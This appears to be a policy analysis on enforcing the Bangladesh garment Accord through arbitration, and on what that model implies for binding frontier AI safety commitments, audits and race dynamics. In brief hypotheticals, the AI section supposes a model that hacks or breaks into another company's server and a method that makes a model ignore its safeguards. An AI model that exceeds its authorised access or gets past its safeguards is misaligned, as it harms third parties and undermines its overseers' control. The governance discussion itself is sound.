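The unions had brought the 2016 cases under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which suit commercial disputes between companies. In 2019 a group of lawyers published an alternative, the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration. These adapt the UNCITRAL rules to disputes over companies' harm to human rights, with new provisions on transparency, claims by many parties, arbitrators' expertise, and parties who cannot easily afford a case. Individuals, unions, companies and states can use them.

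No case under the Hague Rules appears to have become public. One likely reason is that the rules apply only if the parties agree to arbitrate. *Draft BHR Rules Final version for Public consultation*, from CILC, the Dutch organisation that hosted the project, lets them agree in a contract or after a dispute begins. People harmed by a company often have no contract with it, and the company has little reason to accept arbitration afterwards. The Accord avoided this problem by getting the brands' consent in advance.

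The Hague Rules have had more visible influence as a model for other rules. UNI and IndustriALL based their own rules, dated July 2021, on them. The Accord's organisation published these as the International Accord's *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* (2023). Christy Hoffman of UNI explained the reason for the new rules in UNI Global Union's *GS Hoffman addresses international labour relations body about new rules for international* (2024), saying that the 2016 cases had produced a good result but that the process was "simply too expensive and onerous" to repeat.

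As written, the labour rules are much faster. Unless the parties agree otherwise, one arbitrator hears the case instead of three, and if they cannot agree on an arbitrator within 14 days, the PCA chooses one. Any hearing should normally take place within 30 days of the first planning meeting. The arbitrator must give a final award within 180 days of the start of the case, unless the PCA extends the deadline. In the first Accord case, 180 days from the unions' notice would have ended on 4 January 2017, a month before the tribunal was complete.

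The six-month deadline looks too short for a claim over hundreds of factories. The parties to the 2016 cases were still exchanging documents sixteen months after the first notice. The deadline would better suit a claim about one missed repair at one factory. The unions might never have thought such a claim worth the expense under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules.

A brand also takes a bigger risk by withholding documents, because the arbitrator may infer that they would have hurt its case, or may reverse the burden of proof and require the brand to disprove the claim.

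The rules reduce the unions' financial risk in several ways:

- Each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it loses. The loser normally pays the other costs, but the arbitrator can divide them differently in view of each side's means.
- The arbitrator can ask the brand for a larger deposit than the union, and no deposit may be so high that it keeps a party from taking part. In 2016 the two sides paid equal deposits.
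- The PCA can charge some or all of the costs to a fund set up under the agreement, if there is one.

Brands would also find it harder to stay anonymous. Soon after the planning meeting, the PCA normally publishes the parties' names, the industry and the agreement in dispute. It later publishes the notice of arbitration, the response and the arbitrator's decisions. Hearings are open only if the parties agree. The arbitrator must protect confidential business information and anything the arbitration agreement makes confidential. The 2021 Accord kept secret which brand bought from which factory, so the PCA would probably have to remove factory names. It would have less reason to hide the brand's name than the tribunal had in 2017.

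The labour rules also add conciliation, which is similar to mediation. Early in the case, the PCA invites the parties to try it, unless they have already done so or agree that it would be fruitless, or the PCA thinks it would not help. The arbitration continues in the meantime unless both sides agree to suspend it, so a brand cannot delay the case by entering talks it does not mean to finish. The conciliator cannot later act as arbitrator, and neither side can use the other's offers as evidence.

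### What an arbitrator could order

The labour rules do not cap remedies. An award can include compensation, an order to carry out the contract, and guarantees that the breach will not happen again. If the losing brand ignores an order to act, the arbitrator can add a financial penalty. The union must still show that the brand broke the agreement, so a power to award compensation would not by itself have secured the hazard pay the unions wanted in 2016.

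An arbitrator can also act before the final award if someone is in danger. In the example of the overloaded columns, the union could ask for an immediate order that the brand require the owner to move workers off the dangerous floors. That would be better than waiting a year for an award, but the union would first have to get an arbitrator appointed. If the arbitrator later found the order unjustified, the union might also have to pay for the harm it caused. The factory owner, who is not a party, could refuse to move the workers.

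Some people who could not start a case under the 2013 clause might be able to join one. The arbitration rules let an arbitrator admit a third-party beneficiary, someone who did not sign the contract but whom it is meant to benefit. Garment workers are obvious candidates, since the Accord exists to keep them safe. But whether they qualify depends on the agreement's wording and governing law, and a brand would surely contest it.

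The parties also agree to treat any dispute under the rules as commercial, so that the New York Convention will cover the award. A judge might still decide independently whether the dispute is commercial.

A larger difficulty is that the unions wrote the new rules, which apply only if the brands accept them. The Fashion Law calls the streamlined procedure in the 2021 agreement "optional". If both sides must choose it after a dispute has begun, an accused brand has good reason to refuse, since the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules are slower, cost the unions more and make it easier for the brand to avoid being named publicly. The new rules will help the unions most against a brand that has accepted them in advance.

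### Eight years without a known case

Dunning and Tompkins counted two arbitrations under the Accord by 2022, and Hoffman still referred to the same two in June 2024. No later arbitration appears to have become public. A case under the labour rules would be easy to notice because the PCA would normally name the parties. A case under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules could stay secret for longer, as the first two did for more than a year.

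So many repairs were still outstanding in June 2026 that at least some brands have probably done too little. This weakens the explanation that supporters of arbitration could offer, that the 2016 cases taught the brands to keep their promises. Hoffman's complaint about cost is a more convincing explanation for the first few years, but less so after 2021 if the unions could really use the cheaper rules.

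The unions may also have settled disputes through the Steering Committee under the implicit threat of arbitration. That would be a success for the clause, but it would leave almost no public evidence.

### Pakistan

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. The disaster was as sudden and terrible as the Rana Plaza collapse seven months later, but the Accord was not extended to Pakistan until January 2023. A disaster alone was evidently not enough to produce a binding agreement there. By 2023, the brands and unions had a tested contract and an organisation to run it, so they had much less to devise for Pakistan than for Bangladesh.

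The Pakistan Accord covers textile suppliers as well as garment factories, according to the International Accord (2022). Labour groups had criticised the Bangladesh programme for neglecting this part of the supply chain. The Pakistan Accord had a three-year term and became an addendum to the framework contract after 2023.

The Pakistan Accord's term ended in December 2025, and the parties renewed it in its existing form from 1 January 2026. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* reports that more than 100 companies had signed again. Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, indicated that they did not intend to sign. IndustriALL called this "completely unacceptable" but could do little about it. The unions might still bring a claim over a brand's conduct while it was a member, but they cannot take the brand to arbitration under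 the renewed agreement if it does not sign.

Under the older agreements, a brand could leave by not signing the next one. The newer agreements renew automatically, which makes leaving less convenient. The Pakistan Accord runs until the end of 2026 and then renews until the end of 2029. The framework agreement's first three-year term also ends in late 2026 and then renews for another three years.

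### Lesotho and Dindigul

Dunning and Tompkins describe two other agreements that apply the Accord's approach to violence and harassment against women in garment factories. In Lesotho, three fashion brands, a factory operator, and several unions and women's rights groups signed a set of agreements in 2019 that the parties can enforce through arbitration seated in the United States. In the Indian district of Dindigul, H&M and its supplier Eastman Exports signed an agreement with union and labour organisations in 2022. Dunning and Tompkins could not tell whether this agreement provided for arbitration.

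In both places the factory's operator signed an agreement, whereas no factory owner signed the Bangladesh Accord. A tribunal under the Lesotho agreements could therefore, in principle, give orders directly to the company that employs an abusive supervisor. This is useful in harassment cases because a brand in another country can't discipline a supervisor, and harassment isn't something an engineer can find by inspecting a building.

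A contract with one operator can set detailed duties for its managers, but it protects only that operator's workers. The Accord could cover far more factories because none of their owners had to agree to it. No arbitration under the Lesotho or Dindigul agreements appears to have become public, so their enforcement terms remain untested, like most of the Accord's.

### Beyond clothing

Dunning and Tompkins list only clothing industry agreements as copies of the Accord, but they would like oil and gas companies to sign a similar agreement on climate change. The 100 largest companies carry out 70 to 80% of the world's oil and gas activity, so a contract could cover most of the industry with fewer signatories than the Accord had. These companies are also familiar with arbitration, which they already use for disputes worth billions of dollars.

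The comparison is more encouraging about the procedure than about companies' motives for signing. A clothing brand could help pay for fire doors and keep selling clothes as before, but a serious climate agreement might require an oil company to sell less oil. State-controlled companies account for well over half of production, and their governments may not want outside arbitrators to judge national energy policy. Dunning and Tompkins think suitable public-sector counterparties already exist, but they do not name one that is ready to sign and pay for a case.

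Hoffman is more hopeful. She expects the labour rules to make arbitration "a reality for all kinds of global agreements" and says employers increasingly want agreements with an enforcement option. Any parties can indeed adopt the rules for any dispute. But she was promoting rules that her own organisation had helped write, and she named no employer outside the clothing industry that had adopted them.

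## What have frontier AI developers promised, and who decides whether they kept it?

Frontier AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, but none appears to have given an outsider the right to take a broken promise to binding arbitration. The table compares five AI commitments with the Accord on four features that helped make the brands' promises enforceable.

| | Counterparty who can demand performance | Duties definite enough to breach | Independent fact-finder | Adjudicator whose ruling binds |
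|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord (2013) | The unions | Yes for dated repairs, less so for funding | The Safety Inspector | An arbitration tribunal |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None | Publishing a framework by a set date; little else | None | None |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | None | A few; many leave the company discretion | Rarely, and by the company's choice | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Possibly the other member firms | Unclear | None known | None known |
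| Embedded-evaluator pledges (2026) | None | Giving evaluators access, with few public details | Yes, if the companies give enough access | None |
| White House Accord (2026) | None | Hiring an auditor and naming a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | None |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

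Under that last promise, which sounds stronger than anything a clothing brand accepted in 2013, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but these are voluntary and gave neither government a claim against a company that ignored them.

Publishing a framework is the easiest duty to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. By that count, at least four signatories had missed the deadline by many months, and none appears to have faced a formal consequence.

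### What the frameworks commit a company to do

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk management organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria come from a benchmark that one of the researchers had helped write. It is based partly on aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices, so low scores are not surprising. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median, and that gap is harder to excuse.

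The frameworks' vague wording would be the biggest obstacle to enforcing them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Suppose a framework reads, "If a model shows severe cyber capabilities, we may consider delaying its release." A company that released the model the next day could reply that the capabilities were not severe, or that it had considered a delay and decided against one, and even a tribunal with full powers would struggle to find a breach.

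Independent checks were also scarce. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. But the study graded only documents, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. They conclude that the frameworks are better suited to a company's internal planning than to helping outsiders hold it to account.

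Some laws now let governments enforce developers' promises. California's SB-53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

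Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does not stop its rivals from building the same thing a few months later.

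The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Stelling and colleagues had already criticised frameworks that measure a company's risk relative to its competitors, because such terms could let standards fall across the whole industry. That objection applies with some force to a pause that depends on having a lead. If three developers all adopted Anthropic's condition and were nearly level, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. Competition was also the most foreseeable reason a developer would want to break a pledge to pause, so a pledge that stops binding when competitors are close offers little protection when it is most needed.

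Whichever side is right, the policy gave outsiders no way to contest the change. Anthropic's board could approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors. Customers, employees and governments that had relied on the pledge had no right under the policy to be consulted, or to have a neutral person decide whether Anthropic was still bound.

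A signatory brand, by contrast, could decline to sign the next agreement, as four brands did in Pakistan, but it could not delete Article 12 halfway through the current one. If Anthropic had made its pledge in a five-year contract with an arbitration clause, the contract would have run until September 2028, and the company would have needed the counterparty's consent to change it in February 2026. The counterparty might have agreed, perhaps in return for stronger safeguards elsewhere. If it had refused and Anthropic had gone ahead anyway, the counterparty could have asked a tribunal to declare that the pledge still applied.

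Such a ruling would not necessarily have stopped any training, because the tribunal would also have had to find that Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind its models. Dropping the pledge does not prove that they had. Anthropic also might not have made the pledge if an outsider could have enforced it. In 2023, when little was known about what later models could do, a company might reasonably have refused to keep its pause rule unchanged for five years.

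The 2026 policy also arguably conflicts with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and take competitors' behaviour into account. The commitments did not provide for a tribunal to rule on that disagreement.

### An agreement between competitors

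The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that raise safety or security concerns.

Here the developers made promises to one another, unlike in the other AI commitments in the table, so a member firm might in principle complain that another had broken the agreement. It is unclear whether the firm could do more than complain, because the forum does not appear to have published the agreement's text. Members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety also signed a contract with one another, but in it they waived all claims against each other.

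A duty to share information is also unusually hard for a counterparty to police. Suppose one developer finds a way to make its own model ignore its safeguards, and suspects that the same method works on a competitor's model. If it keeps quiet, the competitor has no missed deadline to point to and may never learn that there was anything to share. The unions, by contrast, could read in a public report that a fire door was late. The agreement could still be useful, since firms have a common interest in fixing weaknesses that affect all of them. But it covers what firms tell each other, and does not appear to require a firm to act on a warning it receives.

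### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed embedded third-party evaluators (outside experts who work inside a developer) and coordination across the industry and between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

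These pledges come closest to creating an AI equivalent of the Safety Inspector. An evaluator inside the company could examine a model during training, while there is still time to change course, and might see problems that published safety reports leave out. That would be an improvement on the company assessing itself.

The Safety Inspector's findings had force because Article 12 of the Accord obliged the brands to act on them. Without a similar term, an embedded evaluator who found a missing safeguard could only advise the developer, which could ignore the warning and continue training.

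An evaluator would presumably sign a contract with the developer before entering its offices. The contract could give the evaluator the right to see certain models or publish certain findings, which would make it a kind of counterparty. It could just as easily impose mostly confidentiality duties. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for access also has a reason not to sue.

### The White House Accord

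On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
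2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the document "morally binding", but according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The president's signature therefore did not give the government the role that the unions had under the 2013 Accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the signed document contains none. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared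 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that the document does not limit how fast the companies develop their models.

Some of the duties are still definite enough to break. A company with no outside auditor has clearly not done what it promised. It is much more debatable whether its controls are "robust" and whether a single incident counts as a breach. If a model broke into another company's server, a critic could call that a breach, while the developer could reply that its controls were good and that no controls are perfect.

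The outside auditor is the most promising part. The National Law Review considers it significant that leading technology companies have accepted that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. It also warns that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, a fair reason to leave some decisions to auditors. But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

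Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. An auditor might judge controls it had helped design, or accept a scope so narrow that it missed the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may provide them, but the audits at Rana Plaza raised the same concern about scope. The Safety Inspector's reports became public, but the White House Accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's own directors, and none of its four layers requires anyone to publish them.

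### After the signing

In October, Trump created a federal task force on AI and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The advisers' report will cover three areas, including "model control and accountability". It could lead to firmer rules, although *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law.

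Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and added deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. These deadlines make the promises easier to check than they were in September, since a journalist could, for example, ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor.

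The companies also agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal safeguards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Their help with those standards is probably necessary, because they know their systems better than anyone. But if the forum writes the standards, the companies under audit will have a large say in what counts as passing, and no party like the Bangladesh Accord's unions will be there to oppose them. Crowell & Moring also warn that meeting to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

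The same meeting settled who will review compliance first. Each company "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company has complied with the White House Accord. Independent directors can be a serious check on executives, particularly if they are willing to replace them, but they owe their duties to the company and may have approved the decisions under review. If a committee finds that its company has complied and the outside auditor disagrees, the White House Accord names nobody to decide between them.

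## Who would sign an AI agreement, and who would bring claims under it?

The idea of learning from the Accord when regulating AI predates the promises developers have made since 2023. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) cites the Accord as an example of private regulation, in which companies accept rules that no government has imposed on them. At the time, Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was affiliated with it.

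They use the Accord to show that companies can make a voluntary standard enforceable by writing it into a contract and letting a third party rule on breaches. But they think AI needs something stronger, because voluntary rules don't cover companies that reject them and give the public no formal way to hold anyone to account. Under their proposal, a government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Every company in the field would have to buy oversight from a private regulator licensed by the government. These regulators would compete for customers on price and efficiency, but one whose customers missed the target could lose its licence. The regulators could also fine companies, which the inspectors in Bangladesh could not do.

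Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that this could go wrong, as it did with credit rating agencies. The agencies originally sold ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. Two of them gave Orange County, California, their highest rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. The auditors under the White House Accord will have a similar incentive to please developers, since each developer hires its own. Clark and Hadfield also concede that a field with only two or three developers may be too small to support several competing regulators, which could be a problem for frontier AI.

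They suggest that an industry could start without the government. A consortium of companies would set the criteria, authorise regulators, and later hand its role to a public agency. Until then, the companies would supervise themselves, with no party like the unions to object.

Few later proposals seem to fill that gap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, most of them for agreements between states. One exception is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to coordinate pauses based on model evaluations. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that developers who deal with each other directly could make "binding commitments", including one to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. The paper leaves the structure of any formal agreement to later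 work, so it does not settle who could enforce one.

### Who could take the unions' place?

The unions had a reason to bring claims because they represented garment workers. They could follow repairs in public reports, had some money and free legal help, and did not depend on the brands for income. No candidate for this role in AI has all of these advantages. The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate.

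| Candidate | Motive to bring a claim | Access to facts | Money | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Mixed | Poor | Ample | High, but they are bound by the same terms |
| Employees | Strong for some | Very good | Little | Low |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Weak | Good on computing, poor on safeguards | Ample | Low |
| Insurers | Strong, up to the losses they cover | As good as their policies require | Ample | Fairly high |
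| Large customers | Moderate | Poor before a model's release | Ample | Moderate |
| Civil society groups | Strong | Poor | Little | High, unless developers fund them |
| Governments | Depends on who is in power | Good, if the law lets them demand documents | Ample | Varies |

Rival developers would be the easiest to bring together, since several already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Brands could also bring claims against each other under the Accord, but none is publicly known to have done so.

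Suppose one developer suspects that a competitor skipped a safety test before releasing a model. The developer bringing the claim would have to pay for the case and prove its suspicion from the competitor's internal records. If it won, every other developer and the public would share the benefit. The competitor would also have a reason to look for breaches by the developer that accused it. Two developers that had both broken the agreement would probably not bring claims against each other, so an agreement among rivals could go unenforced when most of them were breaking it.

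A developer might still bring a claim if the case would delay a competitor's product or reveal something about how the competitor works. But developers would bring such claims when they were commercially useful, which may not be when the danger was greatest.

**Employees** know the most, because they can see whether a team ran the tests it promised and whether managers ignored the results. Some signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. But the signatories cannot bring a claim as a group until they form an organisation that can sign a contract, hold money and hire lawyers. An employee who gave evidence could also lose a well-paid job. And employees often own shares that gain value when their company moves quickly, whereas garment workers did not profit from unsafe factories. Instead of bringing claims themselves, employees could report dangers confidentially to an outside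 expert, as garment workers could under the Accord.

**Insurers** have a motive if they would have to pay for an accident. TOVALOP, the tanker owners' agreement on oil spills, required its members to insure themselves against their liability under the scheme, and a federation checked that they could pay. An AI agreement could require the same. An insurer could then demand safeguards before offering cover, but it would be more likely to raise its price or refuse the business than to ask a tribunal to make a developer act. Its motive is also limited by the size of the policy, because an insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in one that does a thousand times more damage.

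**Large customers** could use their contracts to get developers to join the agreement. Dunning describes "TOVALOP clauses" in tanker hire contracts, in which the owner guaranteed that it belonged to the TOVALOP scheme. A bank buying access to an AI model could ask the developer for a similar guarantee. Clark and Hadfield note that companies such as Nike, Apple and Walmart already use contracts to impose standards on their suppliers. But customers mostly see a model after its release, and a bank that has built its services around the model will not want a tribunal to order its withdrawal.

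**Civil society groups** have a motive to bring claims, but developers have given them little right to act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates developers' voluntary commitments as failing in this respect because the people affected cannot contest a decision to deploy a model. A contract could give a group the right to act by making it a party. The labour groups that witnessed the Accord did not have that right.

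The group would also need money for deposits and lawyers. The developers could pay into a fund in advance, as long as they could not stop paying once the group brought a claim. Deciding which group should sign is harder. IndustriALL and UNI could claim to speak for garment workers because the workers' unions belonged to them. Nobody has chosen an AI safety organisation to represent the public, and such organisations disagree about which dangers matter most.

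**Governments** can pay for a case and pass laws to obtain evidence. The American advocacy group ARI proposes that private verifiers could help examine developers, but that only the government should impose binding consequences. That would make enforcement more accountable to voters, but not necessarily more thorough. Clark and Hadfield cite an inspector at the US aviation regulator who was responsible for nearly 400 people carrying out checks for the regulator at manufacturers, and who reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year. A government that wanted to enforce safety promises would also have less need of a contract, because it could pass a law covering every developer in the country.

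Since no existing body fits, the signatories could create one. Oil companies did this for CRISTAL, the fund that paid for spill costs above TOVALOP's limits. According to Dunning, a company in Bermuda held the money and was the counterparty to the members' promises. But he thinks no one in the oil schemes played the unions' part, so a new legal entity is not enough by itself. It would need directors whom the developers could not choose or remove, and enough money for a long case.

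Such a body could learn of a breach through a procedure like the Accord's, under which complaints could come from the executive director or chief safety inspector as well as from unions and brands. Under an AI agreement, an evaluator working inside a developer could likewise begin a complaint, and a separate organisation could then take it to arbitration. The evaluator would supply the facts, and the organisation would supply the money and would not need the developer's goodwill to keep working. This division seems more promising than looking for one claimant with every advantage in the table.

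### What could anyone withhold?

A brand could threaten to take its orders away from a dangerous factory, usually at little cost to itself. AI developers would be policing themselves. A developer could not blame a supplier for failing to install a safeguard on its own model, but it would also bear the loss from enforcing its promise.

The threat of lost orders probably did more than arbitration to get factories repaired, so an AI agreement that copied only the arbitration clause would copy the part of the Accord with the weaker record.

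Control over computing power is the nearest substitute. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips from a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which means that others can see who has it, refuse to supply more, and measure how much each developer has.

Suppose a developer and the cloud company whose data centre it rents both sign an agreement, and a tribunal finds that the developer trained a model without a safeguard it had promised. The agreement could require the cloud company to refuse the developer's new training runs until the developer added the safeguard, while continuing to run the models that customers already used. The Accord put similar pressure on factories that refused to take part.

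Getting the cloud company to sign would be difficult because it would be promising to turn away one of its largest customers, who could move to a competitor that had not signed. It may also have a stake in the developer's success, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic and Microsoft does in OpenAI. Some developers also own their data centres or, like Google, design their own chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, signed the White House Accord, but it promised controls on its own models and did not agree to withhold chips from anyone.

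Governments can do more, because they can restrict exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries should be barred from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified how they regulate frontier AI. An export ban is a blunt way to enforce one company's promise, since it affects every other chip buyer in the country. But of these proposals, it is the most similar to a large buyer threatening to take its orders elsewhere.

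### Would binding terms change a race?

Two mathematical models help show when an enforceable promise might make a difference. In both, developers race for a large commercial prize, and caution slows them down.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models races between two developers. In every round, each developer acts either safely or unsafely. Acting safely costs money, while acting unsafely multiplies a developer's speed by a factor *s* but creates a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out its winnings.

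Suppose *s* is 1.5, *p* is 50%, and the prize is worth 100. Ignoring small costs and revenues along the way, two safe developers finish together and get 50 each. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast and has a 50% chance of keeping it, so its expected return is 75 and its safe rival gets nothing. If both are unsafe, each can expect 37.5. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were safe.

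This conflict arises when *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 33% to 78% in the example. Above that range, developers tend to be safe out of self-interest. Below it, the two developers' combined gain from speed is greater than their combined loss from disasters.

Han and colleagues then let the developers agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a developer signs and then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also slows itself down. Nobody can punish a developer that never signed.

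The researchers simulated 100 developers that tended to copy their more successful peers, to see which strategies would last. In much of the range where the conflict arises, the most common strategy was to sign, keep the promise, punish cheats, and act unsafely towards anyone who refused to sign. Unsafe behaviour was rarer than with punishment alone, but some cheats survived when punishing harmed the punisher as much as the cheat. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, but worked less well when the penalty was smaller.

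These results support giving enforcement to someone outside the race, who does not fall behind by bringing a claim. They also depend on assumptions that favour agreements: that the other party can see when a developer has cheated, and that punishment begins while the race is still going on. The Accord cases took almost two years. A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that took the risk, so when Han and colleagues call unsafe behaviour "collectively preferred" at low risk, they count the developers' interests but not the public's.

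Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes the opposite, that a catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them. In the model, three developers decide how much of their computing to devote to research that makes models more capable. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. At full speed, each uses half its computing for this research, the race lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and uses them as an illustration, not a forecast.

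He asks how far another month of delay must reduce the danger before developers will accept it. If they decided together, they would accept a month that reduced the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for being paid later. A developer racing alone demands a reduction of

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 points, because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. The second is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 points, for the risk of losing the prize. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what the developers would require if they decided together.

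| Gan's scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Every developer raises safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing | 75% | 54% |
| One developer almost stops its research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common limit delays the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| The common limit that is best for the developers together | 0.06% | 6% |

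The second row is Gan's estimate of what audits like those in the White House Accord might achieve. The audits make the race safer, but a developer still gains as much from being first, and in the model developers respond to the lower risk by racing harder. Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race.

That is true in his model, but it slightly understates the value of audits. They reduce the chance of catastrophe by 21 points, not far short of the 28 points from a common limit with a one-year delay, and developers would probably accept them much more readily. But the estimate is optimistic in another way, because it assumes that audits would lead every developer to do five times as much safety work, and the White House Accord does not require any particular amount.

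The case for a binding contract is strongest for limits on the speed of development. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to respect a common limit would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. A tribunal could change that incentive only if the penalty were large and came quickly. A payment of $2.3 million, the amount of the second Accord settlement, would hardly deter a company that expected to win the whole market.

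The numbers deserve little weight. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the best common limit still reduces it to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less of the gap. If a full-speed race would take less than about 13 months, the model cannot explain why developers would choose the pace he assumes. The more robust general point is that a promise to be careful and a promise to be slow have different effects and need different penalties.

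### Developers that do not sign

Brands could afford to sign the Accord even though Walmart and Gap stayed out, because repairs added perhaps a few cents to the price of a shirt. An AI developer that agreed to limit its speed of development could lose the race to one that didn't. In Gan's third scenario, when one developer almost stops, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit that a common limit would bring.

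The agreement could avoid this by taking effect only once enough developers had signed, much as agreements do in the model by Han and colleagues. But PVH's 2012 memorandum had such a condition and never took effect.

Even if every current frontier developer signed, others could catch up. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a training cost of about $5.6 million for a model it said beat leading American models on several tests. Seventeen Chinese developers adopted safety commitments in 2024, so they would not necessarily refuse an agreement. But those commitments are voluntary, like the American ones, and a Chinese company may be unable to accept foreign evaluators without its government's approval.

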